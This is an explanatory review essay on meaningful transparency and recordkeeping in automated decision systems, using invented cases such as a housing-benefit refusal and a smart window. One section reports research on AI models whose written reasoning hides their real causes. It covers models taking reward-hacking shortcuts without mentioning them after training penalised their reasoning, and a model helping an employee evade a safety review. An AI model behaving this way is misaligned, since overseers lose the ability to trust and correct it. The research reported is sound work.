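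The test of producibility rules out explanations that nobody can generate, that privacy law forbids, or that an organisation lacks the skills to produce. Murray-Rust and colleagues doubt, for instance, that anyone will be able to trace a language model's choice of a particular word to precise inputs and parameters. Unlike the other two tests, this one concerns what a designer can deliver and has little to do with what makes the result meaningful. A council could also use it as an excuse if it bought a system that nobody could explain and then claimed that an explanation was not producible. The council should therefore apply the test before signing the contract.

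In *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*, Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea (2023) tried to write and draw clear accounts of data systems at the UK's welfare department, the BBC and the National Health Service for discussions with members of the public. They look further beyond the individual, arguing that transparency should help diverse publics understand what a system means for society, so that people can debate whether and how to use it. The council's residents, for example, could debate whether help with rent should depend on a monthly automated check at all.

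### What the accounts make of one letter

| Account | What the council's letter achieves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | Correct, readable figures for the claimant | For a judge, the reasons for counting by calendar month |
| Norval and Singh | The facts behind the refusal | The fact that she would qualify in June |
| Mei and colleagues | A true and understandable account of her own case | Perhaps nothing, unless the council left out June to discourage her |
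| Suzor and colleagues | The rule and the facts behind one decision | Who or what made the decision, and detailed data for outsiders |
| Felzmann and colleagues | A sign that the council is willing to explain itself | Evidence of how it has treated earlier complaints |
| Murray-Rust and colleagues | An explanation in terms of her own paydays | A review that could change the result |
| Bates and colleagues | An example that people could use in a public debate | An account of how the system affects claimants in general |

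These verdicts come from applying each account to an invented case, and the researchers might disagree with some of them. But they lead to very different repairs. An official could add a sentence about June to the letter in an afternoon. Releasing data on individual claims would require statisticians, and lawyers to protect claimants' privacy. To let reviewers consider annual income, the council would have to change its rules, not just improve the letter.

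### Understanding without the power to act

The claimant understands why the council refused her, but she has no way to reverse the decision. Murray-Rust and colleagues would not call this transparency meaningful, because they require it to be connected to action. They quote the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's remark that transparency has limited consequences "when the choice is nil". Bates and colleagues cite a similar argument by Jonathan Obar, one of the researchers behind the NameDrop experiments, that access to information has little value unless people also get tools for acting on it.

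Mei and colleagues set a less demanding ideal, which is that people can decide for themselves whether a system and its decisions are trustworthy. The claimant can do this, and she may well conclude that a system that mistakes two paydays for a pay rise is untrustworthy.

Both positions have awkward consequences. If understanding is enough, the council could abolish reviews without becoming less transparent. If transparency is meaningful only where people have a remedy, a council that allows no appeals could argue that explaining its decisions is pointless. Identical letters from two towns could also be judged differently because only one town has an appeals tribunal. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that last consequence, because they assess a particular technique in a particular context and do not expect one verdict to hold everywhere.

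The dispute depends partly on what counts as action. The claimant can apply again in June, warn her colleagues or contact a newspaper. If all of these count, almost any information people understand will support some action, so the test excludes very little. If only a formal remedy counts, the letter fails the test. It is more useful to name the action the recipient needs. Here, the claimant needs a reviewer who can look at her income over a longer period, because nothing else will pay her rent for May.

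People can also have power without understanding. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite Walmsley's argument that people can contest a decision without fully knowing how the system made it. A claimant whose letter stated only that her income was too high could still demand that an official review her case. But she might send in payslips to prove that she had not had a pay rise, and lose because the decision was not based on one. Understanding makes a challenge more likely to succeed, even when people can make one without it. Power and understanding are therefore best assessed separately, and an organisation that provides one should not get credit for the other.

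### Whose understanding counts

Several people may need to understand a system even if it affects only one person at a time. In medicine, research has often concentrated on the doctor. In *Meaningful Transparency for Clinicians*, Schor, Kallina and colleagues (2024) adopted the four conditions of Cobbe and colleagues and asked 15 gynaecologists in the Netherlands and the UK what would meet them. Their example was a machine-learning model, not yet used in hospitals, that marks ovarian cancer on CT scans.

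At a workshop in Amsterdam, ten of the gynaecologists worked in four teams to sort 28 cards, each printed with a recommendation from published reviews on how to make AI understandable to users. Two teams put 11 cards in a pile for less relevant advice. Both rejected the same four cards, including the advice to personalise explanations and to use metaphors. The whole group then arranged its categories on a wall by how important each kind of information was and when a doctor would need it. The researchers individually interviewed six gynaecologists, one of whom had attended the workshop, and asked them to criticise and edit this map.

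The gynaecologists cared more about why they should use the model than about how it worked. Before a hospital introduced it, they wanted to know its purpose, what help it would give and how it would fit into their work. They also added an evaluation category, covering risks and outcomes for patients. They gave lower priority to explanations of individual results, which are the focus of much technical research. Participants also distinguished the needs of beginners from those of experienced users of a tool. One, who said "if I trust the system, I'm fine", expected to want less background information as he used the tool more.

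The study was small, and its participants were unusually interested in AI. All of them had surgical experience, so other gynaecologists might have different priorities. The interviews also confirm the workshop's results less strongly than they seem to, because the interviewees commented on a finished map instead of building their own. But the study shows that a list of good practices for "users" can miss what a specific group of users wants.

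Schor and colleagues did not study patients, though they urge others to do so. Murray-Rust and colleagues observe that this kind of transparency is meaningful for clinicians but less so for patients, who benefit only indirectly, through better care. A patient may want to know whether a model influenced her diagnosis, whether her doctor agreed with the model and whether she can get a second opinion. A chart of the model's performance in clinical trials could help her surgeon a great deal, but it would not answer these questions.

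The indirect benefit can still be substantial. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that doctors who understand how a model reached its recommendation can decide whether to keep or change their own judgement, which improves their practice and so helps their patients. On this view, a patient may gain more from her doctor understanding the model than from understanding it herself. Whether the doctor must tell her about the model is a separate question. Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, notes that this obligation is commonly accepted and examines four arguments for it, based on risk, patients' rights, autonomy and whether the information is material to a patient's decision.

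At the benefits office, too, an official who understands the calendar-month rule can spot a double payday and correct the result, which would help the claimant more than a letter. But this works only if the official has the time and authority to intervene and is on the claimant's side. If the two disagree, the claimant needs information that does not depend on the official's goodwill. Doctors and patients usually want the same outcome, so a patient can more safely rely on her doctor's understanding than a claimant can on the council's.

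### The burden on individuals

If decision subjects need their own information, they may also be expected to use it. Cobbe and colleagues object that explanations of models often leave it to people to understand and challenge decisions about themselves. They see no obvious reason why people who can seldom avoid such decisions should also have to evaluate the models behind them. Focusing on the individual and the model also draws attention away from the organisation that chose to use it.

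Users of commercial products can be in much the same position. Felzmann and colleagues point out that once someone has bought most of her devices from one company, refusing one part of its service may stop the rest from working properly, and switching to a competitor is expensive. Better explanations do not solve either problem, and they may leave her worse off if the company can then argue that she knew what she was accepting.

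The burden is also wasteful. Of the 150 claimants on four-weekly pay whom the council refused, about 80 would have succeeded if their group had been refused at the same rate as everyone else. If each of those 80 spent three hours working out what had happened, they would spend 240 hours in total finding the same fault, which an auditor with access to the claims data would need to find only once.

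One reply is that people can act together. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, which kept workers from sharing information about the people who hired them. Two researchers built Turkopticon, a site where workers could expose bad employers and push for better jobs, so no worker had to investigate every employer alone. But people can organise only if they know they have a problem in common. Claimants who compare letters listing their paydays might notice a pattern, but they probably won't if they are told only that their income is too high. Good individual explanations can therefore help people start to act together.

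Another reply is to delegate the work. Bates and colleagues describe Obar's proposal for intermediary organisations, similar to trustees, lawyers or accountants, that would interpret complex information and protect people's data on their behalf. A welfare adviser who sees dozens of refusals could do this for claimants, but somebody would have to pay for it. Even Bates and her colleagues, who were professional researchers and worked in partnership with some of the organisations they studied, struggled with gaps between what insiders and outsiders knew, uncertainty about the systems and a lack of resources.

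The third reply is to make regulators and courts the main recipients. This fits the approach of Cobbe and colleagues, who write that records of a system need not be for decision subjects. A regulator can demand material that a claimant could never obtain, and can order a change that benefits everyone. Felzmann and colleagues likewise argue that users need effective accountability from outside the organisation, and that without clear rules and enforcement, users are left to judge for themselves whether a company is trustworthy. But regulators can become too close to the companies they oversee. Bates and colleagues cite the law professor Margot Kaminski, who wants third parties to scrutinise the regulatory process as well, which she calls "second-order transparency".

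The objection is right about who should do most of the checking, but it does not justify telling decision subjects less. A regulator may take two years to correct the calendar-month rule, but the claimant has to decide this week whether to request a review. She also knows things the regulator does not, such as when she was paid and whether she can afford to wait until June. She should be able to question the decision without being responsible for finding faults in the whole system.

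### Where the accounts agree

The accounts state or assume four criteria in common:

- **A specific recipient.** The organisation chooses the information for particular people and for what they need to find out.
- **Truth without misleading gaps.** The information is correct, and it includes whatever the recipient needs to avoid drawing a false conclusion from it.
- **Comprehensibility.** The recipient can follow the information with the knowledge and time she has, which limits its quantity as well as its difficulty.
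- **Usefulness.** The information helps the recipient, or someone acting for her, to do something she has reason to do, even if that is only to judge whether the system deserves her trust. The accounts disagree about whether she must also have the power to change the outcome.

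## Recording what the system did and why

An explanation can meet these four criteria only if somebody kept the facts behind it. The council could list the claimant's two paydays because its system had stored the date of each payment. If the system had stored only the monthly total, the letter would have contained an unexplained £2,200, and rewriting it could not have recovered the dates. An interface can select, summarise and translate what is on record, but anything it adds is a guess.

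### Records for each stage of a decision

Cobbe and colleagues call a system reviewable when the organisation responsible for it keeps the records that others need to assess it. These records cover what people did as well as what the software did. The four stages of their framework fit the council's system, even though it uses a fixed rule rather than a trained model.

| Stage | What happens | Records to keep | Question the council could then answer |
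|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Managers define the problem, assess the likely effects and buy or order the system | Aims, minutes, impact assessments, contracts | Did anybody consider people paid every four weeks? |
| Model building | Developers collect and prepare data, then build and test the model | Data sources, chosen measures, rejected alternatives, test results | Why does one month's pay stand in for a person's income? |
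| Decision-making | Staff and software make decisions and act on them | Inputs, outputs, software version, what staff saw and entered, later effects | Which payments did the system count, and did an official check them? |
| Investigation | Auditors examine the system, and the organisation releases information | Reasons for each audit, findings, repairs, recipients of each disclosure | Has anyone found this fault before, and what did the council do? |

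The council's mistake may well date from commissioning, when somebody chose to count by calendar month. This stage is easy to overlook because it ends before the system makes any decisions. If the contract obliges the supplier to provide information and submit to audits, the council can also avoid the secrecy that defeated the Australian applicant for a rental subsidy.

Developers building a model may make consequential choices that seem minor to them. A school that wants to predict which students will succeed might measure success by average grades, though grades capture only part of it. If the developers record why they chose that measure, someone can question the choice years later.

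The record should also state which definition of fairness the developers used. Cobbe and colleagues cite an American model that predicted which defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the model rated Black people medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers defended it as fair because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice, no model could satisfy both definitions at once. An auditor who finds only "tested for fairness" in the record cannot tell which one the developers used.

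Once a system is in use, the records have to show what happens, because daily practice often departs from the manual. The council's procedure might require an official to check every refusal, but if the log shows that one official approved 60 refusals in two minutes, that official wasn't really checking them.

Cobbe and colleagues advise against recording everything, partly because of the storage it would take and partly because reviewers would have too much to sift through. A huge archive can also have gaps that are hard to notice because of its size. The council could log every message between its servers and still have no minutes of the meeting where managers chose the calendar month. Reviewers with only technical logs would probably look for a technical fault rather than examine the managers' decision.

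Cobbe and colleagues want the organisation to first work out who may have to answer to whom at each stage, and then choose records that would help. But nobody can foresee every question. A council that had never thought about four-weekly pay might have seen no reason to store payment dates. Keeping the original inputs to each decision, at least until the time for challenging it has passed, can help answer questions that nobody expected.

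### A provenance record for the open windows

Records of separate steps are more useful when they show how the steps connect. In computing, provenance is information about where data came from, what happened to it and where it went. Scientists record it so that others can reproduce their results. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) apply the idea to automated systems. They want records to cover the whole decision pipeline, from the inputs behind a decision to its later effects, and to identify the organisations involved.

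The record for the windows that opened on a cold night might look like this. The times, version numbers and temperatures are fictional.

| Entry | Time | Event | Based on | Component | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:40:00 | Reading of 16°C | Living-room air | Living-room sensor | Sensor maker |
| 2 | 02:40:00 | Reading of 17°C | Hall air | Hall sensor | Sensor maker |
| 3 | 02:40:00 | Reading of 41°C | Bedroom air | Bedroom sensor | Sensor maker |
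| 4 | 02:40:01 | Three readings stored and forwarded | Entries 1, 2 and 3 | Storage service | Storage company |
| 5 | 02:40:02 | Average of 24.7°C | Entry 4 | Averaging rule, version 2.1 | Window maker |
| 6 | 02:40:02 | Average above limit, so open | Entry 5 and the 24°C limit | Opening rule, version 2.1 | Window maker |
| 7 | 02:40:03 | "Open" command to motor | Entry 6 | Window controller | Window maker |
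| 8 | 02:40:05 | Windows open | Entry 7 | Window motor | Window maker |
| 9 | 02:41:00 | Heating stays off | Entry 5 | Heating controller | Heating company |

The owner can find out why the windows opened by starting at entry 8 and following the "Based on" column backwards. A command started the motor, and that command resulted from a comparison. The comparison used an average of three readings, one of which was 41. The raw log has no such column, so she would have to infer from the times alone which reading led to which movement, and she would have to search 540 lines instead of nine.

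She can also read the record forwards. Entry 9 shows that the heating relied on the same false average, so closing the windows will not warm the house. Entries 7 and 8 record the command and the opening separately because a command can fail. If the motor had jammed, the record would contain the command without the opening.

The record leads to the bedroom sensor but does not establish that it is faulty, since a reading of 41 could also mean a very hot bedroom. The sensor's history helps distinguish the two. Suppose the reading jumped from 18 to 38 in a single minute at 00:10 and reached 41 only at 02:40. Rooms do not normally heat up like that. Singh and colleagues see provenance as a way to find the component that an investigator must then examine more closely.

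Software can use the same records while the system is running. Singh and colleagues suggest, for example, that a system could avoid acting on data from an unreliable source. If one of the window controller's sensors differs from the others by more than 10 degrees, it might be faulty, but a fire in the bedroom would produce the same pattern. It would be safer for the controller to keep the windows as they are and wake the owner than to ignore the sensor.

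### Where the chain breaks

Software keeps such a record only if someone sets it up to. Developers can program each application to log chosen events, which keeps the record short and relevant but omits events they did not anticipate. An operating system can instead log every flow of data between the applications running on it, without help from their developers. This method is less likely to miss something, but the records can be enormous and hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues expect that many systems will need both methods, along with notes by staff, because software cannot observe what an employee intended.

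People usually lose sight of data when it passes from one company to another. Norval and Singh point out that even a device as simple as a window that opens in response to a weather report depends on a supply chain of data. Suppose the storage company calculates the average itself and sends the window maker only the result. The window maker's record then begins with "24.7°C, received from storage company". That entry is accurate, but the window maker has no record of the reading of 41. When the owner complains, the window maker can truthfully reply that its windows worked as designed.

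The storage company may still have the three readings, but the owner has to match its records to the window maker's. The two companies may use different names for the same sensor, or their clocks may disagree by several seconds. A shared format helps with the names. Singh and colleagues point to PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard that can show which party did what to which data. If the storage company deletes readings after 24 hours and the owner complains on the third day, the evidence is gone, so the companies also have to agree on how long to keep readings and who may see them.

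The companies involved may not want to agree, because a provenance record can show which of them has to pay for a fault. That gives each company a reason to keep poor records or alter them, but it also gives careful companies a reason to keep good ones, which can clear them of blame. Singh and colleagues suggest that companies could make access to each other's records a condition of their contracts. They also call for secure logs. In one common design, every entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the sequence. This reveals later tampering but not entries that were false from the start.

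### Logs and later explanations

The provenance record is a log to which each component adds an entry as it acts. An explanation is an account that a person or program composes from whatever information is available, often after the event. For example, the owner might ask a chatbot in the window maker's app why her windows opened, and be told that the house had stayed warm after a mild evening. The reply is clear and plausible, but if the chatbot composed it without consulting the record, it may not describe what actually happened.

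A faithful explanation matches the process that produced the outcome. The bank gave an unfaithful explanation when it blamed a refusal on an applicant's income, because its model had relied on her postcode. Fluency is not evidence of faithfulness, since a program can describe a false cause as smoothly as a true one. Logs can also mislead, but in a more limited way. Entry 3 correctly records what the bedroom sensor reported, even though the report was wrong about the room.

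This distinction is harder to see in language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many of them write out their reasoning step by step before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought. The model generates this reasoning in the same way as any other text, and it can reach its answer through a different process from the one the text describes. The text still looks like a log because it comes before the answer and seems to lead to it.

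Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set conditions for calling a model's written reasoning faithful. Reversing any step would have to change the conclusion. The conclusion has to depend on the written steps and not on a hidden factor, and the steps have to include every important cause. Barez and colleagues also want the steps to be logically sound, though they concede that a model can reason badly. This last condition is a mistake for accountability, because if a faulty inference led a model to refuse a loan, a faithful account would include that inference.

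### Does written reasoning match the real process?

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from what it did. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate, based on something like a memorised table, with a more exact calculation. Its answer was right, but when asked how it got there, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school, and didn't mention the estimate.

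Other experiments plant a cause and check whether it appears in the model's reasoning. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave models questions with hints about the answers. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's about 39 per cent. Barez and colleagues acknowledge a criticism that such tests can overstate the problem. Leaving out a hint also differs from inventing a false step, and incomplete reasoning can still be informative.

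Researchers can also cut the reasoning short or put errors into it and see whether the answer changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier results in which the answer often stayed the same, which suggests that it did not depend on the altered steps. However, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that the role of the reasoning varies with the difficulty of the task, and notes that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others, though far from perfect.

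Many researchers nevertheless treat written reasoning as a reliable record. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning and found that 217, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, relied on it for a central claim about how a model works or whether the model is safe. These counts are approximate because a language model classified the papers from extracts. Barez and colleagues think developers should keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but they want independent checks before anyone treats it as an explanation.

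One way to test a suspected cause is to change it and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did this for thousands of cases of unexpected behaviour. In one, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining a program that contained a function for drawing random numbers, with two inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the error once in 30 attempts. The experiment shows that the names caused the error without relying on anything the model wrote about itself.

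Karvonen and colleagues do not treat their own written explanations as established, because many probably miss a cause. They also tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions, and none helped another AI system predict which changes would alter the model's behaviour. An explanation of a particular decision is therefore more trustworthy if someone has tested it by experiment.

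Such an experiment requires the same version of the model and a record of the exact input and any standing instructions from the company that runs it. In another of the cases, a model helped an employee evade a safety review, and investigators traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold", which a log of the employee's messages alone would have left out. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars, which is little for a disputed decision but a lot to spend on every chatbot answer.

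### When training changes the reasoning

Developers can accidentally make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalised shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

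Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that features typical of shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions during the run. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused them to fall in the first run. The first run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

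Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such accidents may make a model's written reasoning misleading, leading observers to mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an innocent error. Later models that learn from this reasoning could partly inherit the problem. The article adds that Anthropic does not rely much on written reasoning for the claims in its risk report.

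Accidents like these belong in the model-building records. Someone who reads a model's reasoning after an incident needs to know whether its developers ever penalised or rewarded that reasoning. If they did, a lack of suspicious remarks is weak evidence that nothing suspicious happened.

### Several models working together

Some newer systems divide a task among several language models, called agents, which exchange messages and use tools such as search engines. One agent's mistake can become another's input. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people at a large technology company who had built such systems and used them at work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software development, and five had other jobs, such as product management.

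The builders wanted a log for their own use that was detailed enough to reconstruct a failure. One wanted the log to show what information each agent had fetched and why, how the agent had chosen a tool, and how the agents had interacted. Another wanted to see what information an agent had when it made a decision, because errors could arise at that point. A third wanted step-by-step traces that would let both developers and users jump to the part of a conversation where something had gone wrong.

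An event log can provide most of this, but it cannot fully explain why an agent acted as it did. It can show that an agent chose a search engine over a company database and what text the agent had received beforehand. The reason for the choice usually comes from the agent's own written reasoning, which may be unreliable. A good log would label the choice as an event and the reason as the agent's own account.

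The builders would show users much less. They suggested short summaries of a system's purpose and results, a plain statement of what it could not do, and pictures of how the agents worked together. One builder had tried having models estimate their confidence in each reply. Another thought it was too early to offer users much transparency and wanted to concentrate on developers. These opinions come from builders at a single company, and users might ask for more.

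The "catch-22" of the title comes from a participant who thought businesses would need transparency before they could rely on these systems in the long term, but would first want proof that the systems worked. Another said that people usually don't care about transparency until something goes wrong. That attitude is risky for recording because, although a company can improve a confusing screen after the first serious failure, it can't log that failure retroactively.

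### Privacy, storage and surveillance

Cobbe and colleagues warn that the records used to explain a system's decisions may reveal personal details if they leak, and may attract the interest of police forces or surveillance programmes. The danger is greater for people who are already vulnerable, such as benefit claimants. Encryption and limits on access reduce the danger, and the organisation should also log who opens the records. Each protection adds to the cost and creates more data to look after.

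Limited storage means choosing what to keep. At 4,320 lines a day, the window log grows by about 1.6 million lines a year. The window maker could keep the full readings for 30 days, which would take 129,600 lines, and then reduce them to one figure per sensor per hour. If that figure is the average, it can hide a short fault. Two minutes at 41°C in an hour otherwise at 18°C would raise the average to only 18.8°C. Keeping the hour's highest reading as well would preserve the spike and take little extra storage.

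A smart home's log often records people other than the person who reads it. Norval and Singh list unequal power and access in smart homes with several users among the concerns raised by earlier research. They also describe a lock that opens when it detects a resident's phone. To explain why the door failed to lock one evening, the system has to record which phone it detected and when. The account holder can use the same entries to see when her partner came home or when a lodger went out. The lock may not record a guest whose phone is not registered, but a camera or microphone would, and she has probably never seen the settings.

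Workplaces have a similar problem, since Singh and colleagues say a provenance record may need to include staff actions. The log that showed 60 refusals in two minutes would help claimants whose cases nobody had read. But a manager could use the same log to rank officials by speed, which would encourage the careless checking the log was meant to reveal.

The organisation can limit the harm by recording only what it needs to answer foreseeable questions. The window record needs temperatures, rules and commands, but not who was asleep in the bedroom. An auditor of the benefits office needs to know how long officials spent on refusals, but often does not need the officials' names. The lock is harder because the explanation has to identify the phone. The system could delete the lock's entries after a few days unless somebody reports a fault, and let every resident see what it holds about them.

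## Presenting information to users: place, timing and detail

The nine-entry record of the open windows helps the owner only if she knows it exists, can reach it at three in the morning and can read it. *Disclosure by Design* (Norval, Cornelius and colleagues, 2022) treats these as problems of interface design. It recommends that organisations build a disclosure around what its recipients are trying to find out, and test it on users as they would any other screen. Large companies already employ app designers, but apparently don't ask them to design disclosures.

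### Redesigning a data disclosure

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Norval and colleagues requested or downloaded their own data from 20 popular services, such as exercise trackers, music services and food delivery apps. Most services sent several files in formats intended for software. Times often appeared as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and some values had no unit, as in "distance: 5008". A run and its route were often in separate files, which only someone with technical skills could combine.

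To produce something better, the researchers used Document Engineering, a method for working out what a set of documents should contain and how its parts fit together. Businesses have used it to turn documents written for people into formats that computers can exchange. Norval and colleagues ran it in the opposite direction, for an imaginary app that records workouts and plays music. The app also makes guesses about its users, including their eating habits and mental well-being, to sell targeted advertising. The method has six steps:

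1. The designers establish who will read the disclosure, what those people want from it and what the law requires. In this case the readers are the app's users.
2. They look at what organisations currently disclose and how they group it. The 20 services' data fell into 16 categories, including search history, location and inferences about the user.
3. They examine the documents themselves and compare them with the app that people know. This is how they notice missing units, or a run that has lost its route.
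4. They build components, which are groups of data that make sense together. One component joined each workout to its route and to the music that was playing.
5. They assemble the components into a document that people can find their way around. The prototype had three sections, on the user's account, activities and advertising profile.
6. They put the document into use and keep revising it. The prototype was an interactive web page, which a user should be able to save and open offline.

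The table shows what this could do for a single run. Apart from the distance, the values are invented.

| In the company's files | In the redesigned disclosure |
|---|---|
| start: 1651384800 | Sunday 1 May 2022, 7 a.m. |
| duration: 1860 | 31 minutes |
| distance: 5008 | 5.0 km |
| Hundreds of coordinates, in a second file | A map of the route |
| ad_group: 4471, in a third file | "You saw this advert for running shoes because you run every week" |

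A patient outsider could work out most of the right-hand column, but not the last row, because only the company knows what group 4471 means. Redesigning a disclosure therefore sometimes means adding information as well as rearranging it.

Norval and colleagues tested their prototype against a version made from real companies' files, with the same information in both. They asked 123 people in the UK to use both versions in random order. Participants had to find out when they had accepted the terms of service, how far they had run on one occasion and why they had seen a particular advert. They also rated each version's usability on a standard scale from 0 to 100. Counting only the version each person saw first, the median rating was 32.5 for the files and 80 for the prototype. Even people with advanced technical knowledge gave the files a median of 43.75.

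The median participant answered two of the three questions with the files, feeling very certain about one answer, and all three with the prototype, feeling very certain about each. The researchers measured confidence but did not report how many answers were right, so a design that made people confidently wrong would have scored just as well. The files were also a weak baseline, and comparing two reasonable designs would show more about which features help.

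About 64 per cent of participants ranked checking for unwanted data among their top three reasons for wanting their data, while only 14 per cent ranked moving their data to another service that highly. This may be why the machine-readable files did so badly, since they are good for moving data but poor for checking it. Norval and colleagues would still supply the raw files alongside the interface, so that experts can analyse them and check whether the company left anything out of the readable version.

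### Where explanations appear

Even a well-designed explanation doesn't help people who never find it. In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) measured how far social media users have to go to reach one. They searched the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn and recorded 210 transparency cues. A cue is any part of the interface that refers to the platform's decisions about ranking, advertising or enforcing its rules and gives a reason or source, a path to more information, or a way to act.

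Interaction depth is the number of actions a user must take to reach the first explanation, disclosure or control. A label beside a post has a depth of 0. If the user has to open a menu on the post and then tap "Why am I seeing this?", the depth is 2. Only 18 per cent of the cues appeared beside the content they concerned. Another 49 per cent were in a menu or information panel (median depth 2), 24 per cent were in settings or a dashboard (median depth 4), and 9 per cent were on help or policy pages (median depth 5).

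| | Ranking and recommendations (114 cues) | Advertising (67 cues) | Rule enforcement (29 cues) | All (210 cues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears beside the content | 9% | 36% | 14% | 18% |
| Leads to a record that users can check | 7% | 25% | 14% | 14% |
| Offers a way to contest the decision | 2% | 0% | 31% | 5% |

Ranking shapes nearly everything people see in a feed, yet explanations of it were the hardest to find and among the hardest to check. Guo and Wei attribute the better figures for advertising partly to established systems such as public libraries of adverts. A history or log could also give users a record to check. Without such a record, a user who reads that she saw a post "because you like gardening" can't check whether that is true.

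Many cues let people hide a post or see fewer like it, but only 9 per cent of all cues stated what a choice would affect or how long it would last. Someone who taps "see less" on a post about a football match may be hiding posts about that match, posts from that account or all posts about football. If more football appears the next day, they can't tell whether the control failed or was never meant to cover it.

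Outsiders can easily measure interaction depth, which makes it useful in an audit. However, it does not measure how easily people recognise the path. A clearly labelled page four taps away may be easier to find than one behind an unmarked icon two taps away. It also counts only the steps to the first explanation, even if that explanation is vague.

Guo and Wei call their results snapshots. Platforms vary their interfaces by region, device and account, test different versions on different users and change them often, so the percentages may already have shifted. They are also percentages of cues, so they do not reflect how often people see each one. If every advert carries a label, someone may see it fifty times a day but may never open a settings page. Guo and Wei coded 82 per cent of the cues as helping to make the platform's decisions legible, but they did not check whether the explanations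 were faithful or whether anyone understood them.

### When explanations arrive

The IEEE 7001 engineering standard sets out levels of transparency for users that differ partly in timing. Level 0 means little or no transparency. Level 1 requires accessible information about a system's general principles, and level 2 requires interactive training material. Users can have both before the system acts. At level 3, they can request a brief explanation of what the system has just done, and at level 4, they can request one of what it does in a given situation. Level 5 provides a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs, so users don't have to request it.

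In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) surveyed 40 designers, including engineers and product managers, about the standard and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee considered one of levels 1 to 3 as applied to one of the standard's examples, either a video site's content moderation or a lender's credit scoring. Four found the level appropriate, eleven found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven rejected it.

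Several objections concerned timing. One interviewee thought an explanation after a video's removal would often frustrate its maker, who had already spent time on it. If the site explained its criteria beforehand, the maker could produce a different video. He recognised that early information might tempt insurance customers to lie, but saw a legitimate use for it for video makers. Another saw no point in telling people how a system used their personal data once they had already handed it over. A third wanted refused loan applicants to learn what they could do next, because otherwise the explanation would only justify the lender's decision.

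These comments suggest dividing an explanation according to the choices each part can affect. A loan applicant can use the lender's criteria before she applies, the reasons for a refusal when it arrives, and the deadline for a challenge while she still has time to meet it. If the lender provides all three on the day of refusal, the criteria come too late to help her with that application.

An interface also has to present information unprompted when users cannot know that they need it. The housing benefit claimant would not think to ask about a review if she had never heard of one, and people would not know to ask about a faulty sensor that has not yet opened any windows. By contrast, a social media user can see that a post is odd and ask about it, so a platform can explain most of its rankings on request. People who are interrupted too often may start dismissing messages without reading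 them.

### Why designers make little use of the standard

The standard was meant to be measurable and testable, but some designers could not tell how to meet it. One software engineer said he could not judge whether he had provided "accessible information" without knowing who the users were, what they needed to know or whether they had a disability. Schor and colleagues acknowledge that standards are not design manuals, but a level is hard to audit if two competent people could disagree about whether a system meets it.

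A level's number is a poor guide to how hard it is to provide. Higher levels are supposed to be harder, but half of those who answered the survey expected interactive training, at level 2, to be difficult to provide. Fewer expected difficulty with a brief explanation on request, at level 3 (11 of 31) or level 4 (12 of 31). Higher levels aren't always more useful either, since a continuous explanation can get in the way, and the standard does not recommend level 5 for users in the two example cases.

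Most designers were in favour of transparency in principle. Of the 36 who answered the question, 30 thought designing for it was important and 23 thought it was difficult. Twenty-four of the 40 named lack of time as an obstacle to reaching the levels, and 18 named conflicts with other priorities. Eighteen of the 22 interviewees did not use standards for the parts of a system that users see. Many relied on other resources, such as internal guidelines, and several wanted worked examples. Better wording in the standard would help with some of this, but it would not help where managers refuse to fund the work.

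Most of the designers came from Europe, and the lead researcher recruited many through her own networks. The interviews took place in late 2021, before the final standard came out, so the designers' unfamiliarity with it is unsurprising. Their suggestions, such as giving information at the right moment and not hiding it, are professional opinions that nobody in this study tested on users.

### How much detail to give

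The best-known experiment on this question, published in 2016 in Kizilcec's *How Much Information?*, took place in an online course where students marked each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the marks for harsh or lenient markers. The experiment followed up an incident in an ordinary university class, where students had welcomed the news that their grades would be corrected for inconsistent marking but became upset again when they saw the original and corrected grades side by side.

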